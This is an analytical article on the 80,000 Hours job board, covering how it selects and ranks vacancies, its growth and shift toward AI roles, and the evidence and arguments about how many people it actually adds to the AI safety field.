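# The 80,000 Hours Job Board and Recruitment into AI Safety

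## What the job board is and how it chooses roles

The 80,000 Hours job board is a free online list of vacancies for people who want to do a lot of good through their work. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, picks the roles, and since 2025 it has prioritized those related to advanced AI. Many of these are in AI safety, which covers research, policy and supporting work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI. In 2024, visitors clicked through from the board to employers' pages almost a million times.

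It is harder to say whether this traffic changes who works on AI safety. A person who finds a job through the board might have found the same job a week later on the employer's website, or might never have thought of the field. The board's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and people who accept every published figure can still disagree about that difference. In its annual review for 2018, 80,000 Hours accepted that its help often only sped people up, because they would have reached the same kind of work later anyway. 80,000 Hours (2026) estimates that only a few thousand people work on the risks of advanced AI, so even a few hundred who would otherwise have done something else would be a noticeable addition.

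Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a typical career. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It still considers itself part of EA but aims at a wider audience of English-speaking students and professionals, mostly between 18 and 45. It has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also gave considerable attention to other causes, and the job board still lists some roles in them.

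### How a role reaches the board

According to the board's help page, 80,000 Hours staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations. They also take suggestions from outside experts, colleagues and anyone who fills in a form. They then review each role, which normally takes less than a minute if they know the employer and the type of role. They spend longer on unfamiliar employers and doubtful roles, and sometimes ask someone who knows the area. Roles that pass go on the board with a bullet-point summary that a language model helps to write.

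Staff can't judge much in a minute, so for a familiar employer they presumably make most of the judgement earlier, when they decide that its vacancy page is worth checking. This is in slight tension with the board's stated policy of endorsing the role and not the organisation. The policy allows staff to list a job at an employer whose overall effect they doubt, if the job itself looks useful or would teach useful skills. It covers vacancies at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models. Critics have disputed those listings for years.

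Staff list a role for its direct impact, for the career capital it builds, or for both. A role has direct impact if the person who takes it will work on one of the problems that 80,000 Hours considers most pressing. Career capital means skills, contacts and credentials that help a person do more good later, and it is often the main reason for listing junior roles. Listed jobs are therefore not necessarily in AI safety, and neither are placements. A placement is a case in which 80,000 Hours learns that someone took up a job or other opportunity, such as a volunteer project or grant, that they found on the board.

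Every vacancy on the board is one that the employer has already advertised publicly. What the board adds is attention and a recommendation. That recommendation works in one direction only: 80,000 Hours asks users to treat a listing as a good sign and the absence of one as no sign at all, since its staff cannot review everything. The help page names several places where good roles are likely to be missing:

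- new organisations that the staff have not heard of
- large organisations with too many vacancies to sift
- problem areas where 80,000 Hours has less expertise
- jobs outside the United States and Britain, especially where the advertisement is not in English

The order of the list matters too, since few visitors will read through thousands of vacancies. Staff rate roles, and the sort order that the board labels "Recent Ranked" combines this rating with the age of the listing:

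score = 1000 × (rating + 1) / d^1.8

Here d is the number of working days since publication. A second order, "Ranked", uses the same formula with an exponent of 1.1, which gives the rating more weight. A listing at d = 10 needs a (rating + 1) about 63 times as high as a listing at d = 1 to rank equally under the first formula, and about 13 times as high under the second. Both formulas strongly favour new listings, so a vacancy probably gets most of its exposure in its first few days.

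### Growth since 2017

The board began as a minor experiment with about ten vacancies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), it drew more than 70,000 views in 2017 and brought in several coaching applications each week, but staff knew of no clear case of anyone changing jobs because of it and did not plan to put more resources into it. They changed their minds within months, and a redesign in 2018 raised the number of vacancies from about 20 to over 100. 80,000 Hours reported that traffic had doubled since the first half of that year, and by December it had identified the board's first few placements.

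In a 2020 post on the limits of its services, 80,000 Hours said its staff had reviewed 20,000 listings in the previous year and posted 1,000 of them. One person worked mainly on the board at the time. By early 2022, a curator and an outside team were gathering vacancies from hundreds of sources each week and emailing them to more than 100,000 subscribers, according to *Open position* (2022), 80,000 Hours' advertisement for someone to run the board. Over 180,000 people had used the board in 2021, and it was the second most common way into the 80,000 Hours website, after the homepage.

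The most complete series of figures comes from the review of 2023 to mid-2025, in which 80,000 Hours counted new vacancies and vacancy clicks (clicks from a listing to the employer's own page). The last column of the table shows the number of clicks per vacancy.

| Year | New vacancies | Vacancy clicks | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
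| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

Vacancies tripled between 2020 and 2024 while clicks rose more than sixfold, so a typical listing drew about twice as many clicks. A bigger audience may be part of the reason. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on paid marketing between the start of 2023 and mid-2025, and its newsletter grew from about 179,000 subscribers at the end of 2020 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. But visits to the website as a whole only roughly doubled over those years. 80,000 Hours partly credits a better design. Automation helped cut the staff time needed to run the board by more than half over the two years to mid-2025.

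These figures cover all causes together, and nobody has published a series for AI safety alone. They also measure interest rather than applications or hires, since someone who clicks on thirty vacancies may apply to none. The board recorded 961,519 clicks in 2024. For that year, 80,000 Hours knew by mid-2025 of 142 people who had taken up an opportunity they found on the board, which it considers an undercount.

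It is also unclear whether the board became less selective as it grew. It published more than five times as many vacancies in 2024 as in the year the one-in-twenty figure comes from. This may be because staff lowered their standards or because there were many more good jobs to list.

### The turn towards AGI

80,000 Hours (2025) announced in early 2025 that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It did so because its staff had come to think it plausible that AI companies would build AGI by 2030, and they thought people could still influence the laws and norms for it.

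The board changed less than the rest of the organisation. Writing an article about global health takes time that could go to one about AI, but listing a global health vacancy takes very little, so the board kept listing such roles, with a higher bar. Staff spent less time looking for jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare. They relied more on outside evaluators to identify good employers in those areas, and accepted that they might miss some of the less established ones.

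For AI, 80,000 Hours began tagging certain roles as highlighted. It also rebuilt its employer page, which had shown the leading organisations in each problem area, to focus on organisations with promising openings for work on AGI, including some in biosecurity. It tried new ways of sorting the list by relevance as well as date, but the existing ranking did better than the alternatives in tests at the end of 2025, according to its *Half-year update* for the second half of that year.

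The board shifted further toward AI in July 2026, when it stopped listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), its manager wrote that AI had advanced faster that year than they had expected, that AI capable of transforming society now seemed quite plausible within five years, and that experienced people would do far more good by working on it. The board continued to list roles in biosecurity, nuclear security, building effective altruism and research into broad questions of strategy as before.

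The board also kept junior roles in the three demoted areas, and slightly widened its criteria for them, because they build career capital. Charities in global health and animal welfare, at least those close to effective altruism, train people in habits such as weighing probabilities carefully, and the manager hopes that people who learn them there will later move to AI. The post acknowledges that the charities advertising these jobs value them for a different reason. The board's contribution to AI safety is also harder to count, because the board now regards a first job at an animal charity as partly training for AI work that the person may never take up.

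The manager responded to the worry that the change would drive users away by saying that most users were already choosing AI roles. About 88% of users since the 2025 shift had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, 4% on a balance of the two, and 8% only or mostly on other roles. This is good evidence that few current users would miss the senior global health jobs, but weaker evidence about what people wanted when they arrived, because the board was by then highlighting AI roles and searching less hard for others. The category is also broader than AI safety, since the post counts biosecurity as relevant to transformative AI.

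Users who want the other roles can follow links to boards run by Probably Good (a general careers charity), Animal Advocacy Careers and the Centre for Effective Altruism. *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (2026) reports that the Centre's board carries most of the full-time vacancies that 80,000 Hours lists. Job seekers who use only the Centre's board may well therefore see much of the 80,000 Hours selection.

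### The user portal

For most of its history, the board was the same for every visitor. In the last quarter of 2025, its team launched a beta user portal that recommends jobs to each user and lets them track their applications. A chatbot in the portal helps people explore jobs and prepare for calls with an adviser. The team prioritized this work over traffic and missed its target for clicks that quarter. By August 2026, the board's front page invited visitors to see jobs matched to their background.

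80,000 Hours also uses the portal to collect information about candidates. It previously used a survey that let people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI send their details to more than 100 potential employers and cofounders at once. In 2026 it moved this process to the portal, with somewhat different permissions.

80,000 Hours' headhunting service sends employers lists of suggested candidates, which language models help to draw up. *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* (De Santis, 2026) describes candidate data as the team's biggest constraint and reports that roughly half of the people eventually hired for the roles it searches for were never in its database. The organisation's *Website Privacy Notice* (2026) states that it takes no payment for passing on people's details and asks for explicit consent before suggesting its advisees to employers.

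### The board and the rest of 80,000 Hours

A single career services team now runs the board, the headhunting service and one-to-one advising, as Koehler (2026) explained in a recruitment post. The team had 12 of the organisation's 50 staff in early 2026. Advisers held 1,317 calls in 2024, discussing people's plans and introducing them to others in the field. Headhunters start with what an employer needs. Their service, which the 2025 review calls sourcing, ran 129 searches in 2024 and 187 in a single quarter of 2026, the latter for 79 organisations. People come to the board themselves, and it serves far more of them than the other two services do, with much less attention to each.

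The website, the podcast and a video programme started in 2025 are outside that team. Their main purpose is to explain why AI might be dangerous and what people can do about it. The website had 6.6 million visits in 2024, and the podcast had about 375,000 hours of listening and viewing.

Much of the evidence about 80,000 Hours' influence on careers covers all its services together. In the 2024 EA Survey, a recurring survey of people involved in effective altruism run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for their getting involved. The question was about the whole organisation, and about effective altruism rather than AI safety. 80,000 Hours' own measure, the plan change, records a change in someone's career plans that the person credits to help from any of its services.

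80,000 Hours can help change someone's career plans without the job board. The 2018 review's account of one such change doesn't mention a list of vacancies. A law student who was already interested in effective altruism, and was considering corporate law among other options, applied for advice in 2017. An adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions, which led to an internship and then a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Both the student and 80,000 Hours thought the move would have been unlikely without the organization's help.

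The records can also overstate the board's influence. According to the 2022 advertisement, the board's main purpose is to help readers turn the organisation's advice into specific career moves. Someone who hears about AI risk on the podcast, spends a year reading the website and then finds a job on the board will be recorded as a placement from the board, although most of the persuading happened elsewhere.

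## The case that the board is an important source of hires

Employers have told 80,000 Hours that about a fifth of their top candidates come from the board, and the organization's staff know of several hundred people who found a job or other opportunity there. The AI safety field has only a few thousand people, so the board would matter to it even if only a fraction of those hires were in AI safety. Almost all of this evidence comes from 80,000 Hours itself, which has measured its effect on careers in several ways. The board looks minor in the older measures and much more important in the newer ones, which count hires directly.

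### Plan changes

For most of the 2010s, 80,000 Hours judged its success by plan changes, and counted one only if the person expected to do more good as a result. According to the notes to its 2018 review, staff rated each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 based on how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much more good the person would do. They treated ten changes rated 10 as very roughly worth one rated 100, and added up the ratings into a yearly score.

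| Rating | Typical example | Recorded, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging to give part of one's income to charity | 1,986 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | 133 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI | 20 |
| 1,000 | A move like those rated 100, with about ten times the impact | 1 |

Some of these examples are in AI safety, but the totals cover every cause and every service. The totals also depend on how hard staff looked for them. The number of new changes rated 1 fell by 145 in 2018, and 80,000 Hours thought this was mainly because it had put less effort into tracking them, for example by removing several prominent survey appeals from its website.

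The board hardly appears in these records. Staff asked people with changes rated 10 what had mattered most. Of the 39 answers for 2018, 21 were online research, 12 were one-to-one advising and one was the job board. The board was not among the 42 answers for 2017, or among the 13 answers from people with changes rated 100 over the two years.

These unfavourable figures are weak evidence about the board's current effect. It had only about 20 vacancies until its redesign in 2018, and careers change slowly. 80,000 Hours had found that people took about a year from joining the newsletter to report any plan change, and on average another two years to reach a rating of 100. Most of the people in these figures must have made their decisions when the board was still very small. They also typically named several influences, and the figures count only the top one.

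The career stories in the same notes credit other services too. Zac Kenton was doing a PhD in theoretical physics when he came across effective altruism in the 80,000 Hours career guide, and he decided to switch to AI safety. An adviser later put him in touch with researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning, and he became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. Carina Prunkl had planned an academic career in the philosophy of physics. She learned about AI governance from 80,000 Hours' research, and an adviser pointed her to a research scholars programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which accepted her.

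Prunkl's case suggests that hearing about one specific opening can matter a lot. She heard about hers from an adviser, but a good listing could alert the many board users who never speak to an adviser.

80,000 Hours decided to replace the ratings in 2019. According to its *Our mistakes*, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), followed up with some of the people behind the top changes. She estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. Staff then set up two stricter measures. For "top plan changes", they investigate the most valuable cases in depth. For "criteria-based plan changes", they do a quicker count of people who took a different job or graduate course and who report at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours.

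In 2020, 80,000 Hours tracked 11 net new top plan changes and 188 criteria-based ones. According to the 2022 advertisement for someone to run the board, more than 3,000 people had by then told 80,000 Hours that they had significantly changed their career plans because of its work. This figure is a running total of self-reports and doesn't show how many of those people used the board.

### The 2022 user survey

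80,000 Hours (2022) invited anyone who had ever interacted with it to take a survey of about 20 minutes, and just over 2,100 people responded. 80,000 Hours reports that 61% named it as the most influential resource for their careers, while 7% named the Centre for Effective Altruism. About half said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 1% said it had reduced it. Staff counted 266 criteria-based plan changes among the respondents and considered 19 of them especially impressive. The people who made these changes most often named the website as the most important influence.

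The 61% is hard to interpret because of how 80,000 Hours found its respondents. It promoted the survey three times in its newsletter and twice on its podcast, and put banners on its homepage and the job board. Staff emailed everyone they had advised, people with plan changes rated 1 to 10, and people on an internal list of those who had said 80,000 Hours helped them get a specific job. Team leads wrote personally to people their programmes had affected.

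80,000 Hours staff also emailed the survey to people whose applications for advising they had rejected and to people who had sent in criticism, and they advertised it on Facebook and Reddit. Even so, most respondents probably already had some relationship with 80,000 Hours, and those who had benefited from it had more reason to spend 20 minutes on a survey. A sample of AI safety researchers chosen without regard to 80,000 Hours would presumably give a figure well below 61%. A coding error also caused a significant part of the audience to miss 14 key questions, and staff sent a follow-up email to try to correct this.

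Surveys by other organisations partly avoid this problem. According to 80,000 Hours, 34% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named it among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact, second only to personal connections. In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. It mostly invited people whom it or its advisers already knew. Staff at 80,000 Hours have said that a large share of those respondents considered 80,000 Hours a factor in where they ended up working.

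This evidence makes it likely that 80,000 Hours has influenced many people who now work on AI risk, but it doesn't show how much of that influence came from the board rather than the articles, the podcast or the advisers. The argument for the board has to be that persuasion isn't enough. Someone convinced by the podcast still needs to find a vacancy, and may give up or take another job if nothing suitable turns up. On this view, the board turns interest into hires and should be judged by the number of hires.

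### Placements

Placements are also easier to count. In a discussion of the review for 2021 and 2022, the person who had been responsible for impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours explained that its in-depth case studies of plan changes take hundreds of hours, lag by years and rest on judgement calls, and that 80,000 Hours can't publish them. When a reader asked how many people had changed their plans or found a job thanks to the organisation, the same person offered a list of known placements from the board, calling it "concrete and incomplete".

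In its September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours reported 142 known placements for 2024 and 40 for 2025. The 2025 figure covers only part of the year, and news of placements arrives late, so the lower number doesn't show a decline. Staff think the true number of placements could be up to three times the number they have tracked.

The counts cover all causes and include more than jobs. Some of the positions since 2018 were in what became Effective Ventures Operations, part of the group of charities that housed 80,000 Hours until April 2025. Others were in AI safety or close to it. In a later update, 80,000 Hours names two fellowships among the placements it is particularly excited about: MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and the Horizon Fellowship, which places people with technical expertise in American policy jobs.

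For 2024, the placements can be set against the board's clicks and vacancies:

| 2024 | Known placements | Three times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Placements | 142 | 426 |
| Vacancy clicks per placement | about 6,800 | about 2,300 |
| Placements per 100 new vacancies | 2.6 | 7.7 |

Competition for these jobs is fierce, so it could take thousands of clicks to produce one placement. If one click in twenty led to an application and one application in a hundred led to a job, the board would produce one hire for every 2,000 clicks, which is close to the figure in the last column. Nobody has published the real rates, so this shows only that the higher estimate is plausible.

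A smaller job board for another cause had a rate of known placements of the same order of magnitude. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Program 1 achievements* (2022) reports about 14,000 clicks on the charity's board between August 2021 and April 2022, and eight people who found roles there between the start of 2021 and mid-2022. If the click rate was constant over those 18 months, that is one known placement per 3,500 clicks, about twice the rate for the 80,000 Hours board. The charity suspects that it missed some placements, because job board users seldom report back.

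The low number of placements per vacancy is harder to explain away. Even if there had been three times as many placements, more than nine in ten listings in 2024 would have led to none, and that share would be slightly higher if some programmes each took several people. The board may still be an important source of hires for the field while filling few of the jobs it lists.

The board compares well with 80,000 Hours' headhunting service. Between 2023 and mid-2025, headhunters ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements that the searches had some effect on. The board had almost six times as many known placements in 2024 alone. However, staff apply a much stricter test to headhunting. The 15 cases they counted in the first part of 2025 were all people whom the employer wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route. A placement counts for the board if the person found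 the opportunity there.

The board's importance to AI safety depends on how many of the 142 placements were in that field. If half were, the board helped 71 people into AI safety roles in 2024, or 213 on the higher estimate. Some of them would have already been working in the field, and some would have found the same job anyway. But in a field of a few thousand people, even 71 is a lot for a service that takes so little staff time.

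### The survey of 91 organisations

The best evidence for the board comes from the people who hire. In its update for the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours reports that it asked 91 organisations how useful the board was for finding candidates, with these results:

- Staff learned of about 181 new placements.
- Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 20.8% of top candidates.
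- The median organisation's satisfaction with the board as a source of applications was 8 out of 10, as it had been in 2024.
- The board was sending more low-quality candidates than in 2024.

The 181 placements, about two for each organisation surveyed, support the view that the earlier counts were too low. One survey of employers found more placements than 80,000 Hours had known of for all of 2024 when it wrote its review. People who find a job through the board have little reason to report it, while employers may have a record of it in their application data. But some of the 181 were probably hired in 2025, too recently for staff to have heard about them by other means, so the figure doesn't measure the size of the undercount.

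The 20.8% is the most striking figure in the board's favour, but it is based on answers from only 45 of the 91 organisations. Employers who track where their applicants come from, or who have hired well from the board, were probably more likely to give a usable answer. If 20.8% is a simple average across those 45, and board applicants made up a tenth of top candidates at the other 46, the average for all 91 would be about 15%. If the other 46 had no top candidates from the board, it would be about 10%.

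Even 10% would be a lot for one free website. But the 91 organisations are only some of the employers on the board, which was already collecting vacancies from hundreds of sources in 2022. If staff mainly approached employers they knew had hired through the board, a typical employer would get a smaller share of its top candidates there than these 91 do.

80,000 Hours also doesn't define a "top candidate". One employer might count everyone who reached a final interview, and another only those it offered a job. If the term mostly means finalists, the board could supply a fifth of them but a smaller or larger share of hires. Employers must also decide where a candidate came from. Someone who heard about a job from a friend and then saw it on the board could truthfully name either on an application form.

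The satisfaction score suggests that most of these employers find the board worthwhile, despite having to read a growing number of weak applications. Barnes, who manages the board, writes in *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies* that applicants often have great credentials but don't quite fit, because many roles require a particular set of skills and a lot of background knowledge of effective altruism or AI safety.

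Employers may also value the board because many of its users already know something about AI risk. Many have spent time with 80,000 Hours' articles and podcast, and in the 2022 user survey 59% of respondents counted AI safety and AI policy among the world's most pressing problems. A general job site could send an employer plenty of able candidates, but few would have thought about AI risk before. But as the board's audience grows, the average visitor probably knows less about the field, which is consistent with the increase in low-quality candidates.

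### What employers publish themselves

The public learns employers' views of the board mainly from 80,000 Hours, which chooses what to ask them and summarises their answers. AI safety organisations rarely publish figures on where their hires come from. Recruiters' published writing is about hiring in general, but it is relevant to whether a public list of vacancies can make a difference.

In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* (Richards, Kathuria and colleagues, 2025), Calum Richards, a recruiter at the charity evaluator GiveWell, told job seekers that GiveWell fills a substantial majority of its roles through applications. He added that its public rounds rarely lead it to hire someone it already knew of, because it wouldn't usually open a public round if it expected to fill the job privately. A board that brings such an employer applicants it didn't know of can therefore affect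 who gets the job. In the same discussion, Evan Vandermeer of Open Philanthropy pointed out that many organisations also run closed rounds, to which they invite only people they already know of. The board can't help anyone get those jobs, since it lists only public vacancies.

The Existential Risk Alliance, which runs a summer research fellowship, has published an account of one of its hiring rounds. It received 631 applications from 556 people, nearly half of them for places in AI governance or technical AI safety, and accepted 31 fellows. Applicants had most commonly heard of the programme through personal connections and various sources in the EA community. The second category could include the 80,000 Hours board.

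Each source produced about as many fellows as its share of applications would predict, so applicants who came through personal connections did not do much better than the rest. This is mildly encouraging for the board because it suggests that people without contacts in the field can compete once they know about an opening. But 31 fellows from several sources are too few to rule out a real difference, and a fellowship for young researchers has less reason than most employers to prefer people it already knows.

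## The case that the board adds fewer people than it is credited with

Even a complete count of placements would not show how many people the board adds to AI safety. Someone who finds a research job there might have found it anyway. If not, the employer might have hired another applicant who would have done the work nearly as well. 80,000 Hours would count a placement in both cases, though the field would have had about the same number of people doing about the same work without the board.

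A simple formula allows for both possibilities:

net additions = placements × (1 − a) × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of placed people who would have found the job anyway, and r is the share of the remaining roles that employers would have filled about as well with someone else.

80,000 Hours knew of 142 placements for 2024. If a is 0.5 and r is 0.7, the board's net additions that year were 142 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 21. Both shares are invented because nobody has measured them, and other plausible values give very different answers. The last column of the table uses the higher estimate of 426 placements.

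| Would have found the job anyway (a) | Role filled about as well (r) | Net additions from 142 placements | Net additions from 426 placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 80 | 239 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 21 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 3 | 9 |

All of these estimates are too high for AI safety alone, because the 142 cover every cause. If half of the 142 were in AI safety, the middle estimate would fall from 21 to about 11.

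The number of people the board adds also depends on what the runner-up does. Suppose an employer hires a strong applicant who came through the board and turns down its second choice as a result. If the second choice goes back to banking, the field has a slightly better employee but no extra person. If they take another AI safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gains a person. When someone who already works in AI safety changes jobs through the board, their old employer has to find a replacement.

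### Headhunting and its stricter test

80,000 Hours comes closer to measuring a counterfactual effect in its headhunting. It credits 24 placements at least partly to its 491 searches, or about one placement for every 20 searches. In 2023 and 2024 alone, its headhunters sent employers almost 5,400 suggestions.

Its stricter test, which excludes people who had already applied, covers only the 15 cases from 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks these roles probably wouldn't have been filled otherwise, though it acknowledges that this is hard to establish firmly. The test gives good reason to think that the person hired wouldn't have got the job without the search, which mostly settles a in the formula. It is much weaker evidence of whether the employer would have hired somebody else a month later, so r remains open.

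No board placement could pass this test, because people who use the board apply for the job themselves. A fair equivalent would be to ask new employees whether they would have applied without the listing, and to ask employers what they would have done if that person hadn't applied. 80,000 Hours already surveys employers about the board, so adding the second question would take little extra work.

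De Santis says the headhunting service helped place more than 40 people between the start of 2025 and August 2026, but she doesn't say how many would meet the stricter test. The service's database has more than 16,000 candidates, but about half of the people eventually hired were never in it, so many employers could probably fill a role without 80,000 Hours.

The other half were in the database, but 80,000 Hours has linked only a small number of hires to its searches, so many of them presumably got their jobs by another route. This is some of the best available evidence that people known to 80,000 Hours often find such jobs anyway. It is still indirect, because headhunters may not have suggested those particular people, and employers may not have reported every hire that a search influenced.

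### What people say helped them

The EA Survey provides evidence about the board from outside 80,000 Hours. Rethink Priorities received 2,078 responses to the 2024 survey, which asked people which factors had most increased their ability to have an impact in the previous 12 months. Respondents could choose as many factors as they liked, and the percentages are of those who chose at least one.

| Factor | Share of respondents, 2024 |
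|---|---|
| Personal contact with people in effective altruism | 42.3% |
| Any part of 80,000 Hours | 34.1% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 22.9% |
| GiveWell | 19.0% |
| Local effective altruism groups | 18.2% |
| 80,000 Hours job board (derived) | about 11% |

Rethink Priorities reported that the board received 4% of all selections in 2024. Multiplying that by the average of 2.69 selections per respondent gives the 11% in the table. The board's share of selections rose from 2.8% in 2022, but the two years are not perfectly comparable because respondents could choose only three factors in 2022.

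On these figures, people credit personal contact about four times as often as the board. This fits the sceptical view that people mostly get into impactful work through those they know. But the 11% is not a share of jobs. Someone might choose the board because it showed them what kinds of work exist, even if they never got a job through it, and someone who found their job there three years earlier might not mention it. Most people don't change jobs in a given year, so 11% is fairly high for a list of vacancies.

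The 2022 survey results are less favourable to the board's role in AI safety when split by cause. Rethink Priorities found that respondents who favoured near-term causes, such as global poverty, chose the board more often than longtermists, who give priority to the long-run future and tend to worry more about AI. Longtermists more often chose personal contact, conferences, and 80,000 Hours' podcast and advisers. However, they were also more involved in effective altruism on average, so they may have needed a public list less. The survey also predates the board's turn towards AI, so the pattern may have changed.

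Nobody knows how well the survey's respondents represent the movement, and some of them also reach the survey through 80,000 Hours. When Rethink Priorities excluded those people in 2022, the share naming the 80,000 Hours website fell from 14.6% to 10.4%. Rethink Priorities considered this a large over-correction. Undercounting is probably a more serious problem for a board that now aims at a wider public, because an engineer who found an AI safety job on it but has no interest in effective altruism is unlikely to take the survey.

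A direct question about how people found their jobs would be much more useful. The forum page *Effective Altruism Survey* lists reports on the survey from 2014 to December 2025, and none has a title about this. The 2019 report on careers and skills covered people's plans, their experience and whether they had applied to EA organisations. One of the other reports may include a single question on how people found their jobs, but the subject has never been a focus.

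### Whether employers can take more people

The size of r depends on how easily employers can find someone else. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) complained that every new role on the board seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. He asked how work could be neglected when so many people were competing to do it, and why organisations with money didn't create more jobs.

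Barnes, the board's manager, replied that a cause can need more people even when its organisations lack the management capacity to absorb them. He thought outsiders underestimate how hard it is to coordinate a growing staff. He agreed that jobs at EA organisations are very competitive, but pointed out that many impactful jobs are elsewhere.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint, but it strengthens the case for a high r. If an organisation can manage only three new researchers this year, a better advertisement may change which three it hires but not how many. Nick replied that an employer with 300 good applicants will choose the one who needs the least supervision, and can be so selective only because it already has plenty of people to choose from. He contrasted this with technology companies during the COVID-19 pandemic, which hired quickly and trained people who didn't quite fit.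 He asked why, if management is the bottleneck, funders weren't putting more money into managers and training.

Others in the discussion were divided. Ula Zarosa, who has worked at several EA charities, replied that a charity shouldn't hire people just because they are available, since it can easily end up spending more than the extra work is worth. Ebenezer Dukakis compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advertisement may be accurate, but the customers who go home hungry may not come back. If he is right, the board also leads some rejected applicants to give up on the field, and a count of placements leaves them out.

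People were already competing for jobs at EA organisations in 2019. In that year's EA Survey, which covered all causes, 607 respondents had applied to an EA organisation or planned to work at one but had never worked at one, while 296 had. For AI safety, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026 alone, while the whole field has only a few thousand people. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so an employer who loses one promising junior researcher can probably find another.

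Senior and operational jobs look different. According to Żurek, many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's requirements. She also reports shortages of research managers, experienced operations staff and grantmakers, of whom there are only about 30 to 60 in AI safety worldwide. For such roles r could be low. One placement might add more than one worker, because a good head of operations can let an organisation hire several researchers it couldn't otherwise have managed.

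Żurek had been in the field for four months when she published the review, and she warns that much of her information comes from a few organisations and from anecdotes. But the contrast between junior and senior roles is consistent with what Barnes says about management capacity, so the board's effect depends heavily on which jobs its users get. Twenty experienced managers would probably add more to AI safety than a hundred junior researchers whom employers could easily have replaced. 80,000 Hours hasn't published a breakdown of placements by seniority.

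#### How much better is the best applicant?

By a rough calculation, the runner-up might be nearly as good as the person hired. If 300 people apply and their scores follow a bell curve, the best applicant will on average score about a third of a standard deviation above the second best. Scores also predict job performance imperfectly. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the expected difference in performance is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, which an employer would hardly notice.

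The number of applicants can still matter. Anaeli V., another participant in Nick's discussion, argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would not be noticeably worse, and the community would save a great deal of time. But on the same assumptions as above, the best of 300 applicants scores about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the best of 30, and would probably perform about 0.4 standard deviations better. That improvement seems worth having in an important job, though perhaps not worth 270 extra applications. The board could therefore matter quite a lot to employers even if most of the applicants it supplies are replaceable.

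Finding the runner-up also takes work. A hiring manager quoted in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* explains that an employer with a list of the top candidates for every job would still have to sort and screen them. Extra applicants are useful only if some of them are good. In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, after an internal analysis suggested that its paid advertising wasn't attracting promising users cheaply enough.

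### What the formula misses

The employer survey suggests that 80,000 Hours misses many placements, which is the most obvious reply to the sceptics. If the shares stayed the same, three times as many placements would raise the estimate of net additions from 21 to 64. Sceptics can accept the higher count and still think the board adds few people.

A better reply is that the formula leaves out speed. Suppose half of the 142 people would have found the same jobs three months later anyway, and the jobs would have stayed vacant until then. The board would then have added about 18 years of work without adding any people. If AI companies build AGI by 2030, as 80,000 Hours thinks plausible, work done soon is especially valuable. But competitive jobs rarely stay vacant for lack of one applicant, so the gain is probably greatest in senior roles that employers struggle to fill.

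The formula also considers only whether a role would have been filled about as well without the board. An employee who is slightly better suited to a job may do slightly more good in it every year. These gains could add up over hundreds of hires, and no published figure measures them.

Other job boards also make it harder to tell how many people the 80,000 Hours board adds. The Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Opportunities Board began listing full-time jobs in April 2026, and 80,000 Hours and Probably Good shared job listings with it. Its monthly visitors grew from about 1,500 at the start of 2025 to about 7,900 in mid-2026. The Centre found that 48% of the board's visitors weren't using other popular boards to find EA jobs. Some of these visitors will get jobs that 80,000 Hours staff found and vetted, and 80,000 Hours may never hear about it.

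The overlap between boards also makes the 80,000 Hours board easier to replace. Someone who didn't use it could find some of the same jobs on the Centre's board, so people are probably more likely to find these jobs without it than when there were fewer alternatives. Which effect is larger depends on whether the other boards could find these roles without its help. They could presumably find the well-known employers easily, but the smaller and newer ones would be harder, and 80,000 Hours admits that it misses some of those itself.

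### The missing controlled studies

A controlled study would help settle what a and r are, but AI safety organisations hardly ever run one. In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to the field audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS and the Horizon Fellowship. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. The programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on asking participants. The evaluator did not audit the job board, but mentioned 80,000 Hours' headhunting as the only case they found of anyone coming close to asking what employers would otherwise have done.

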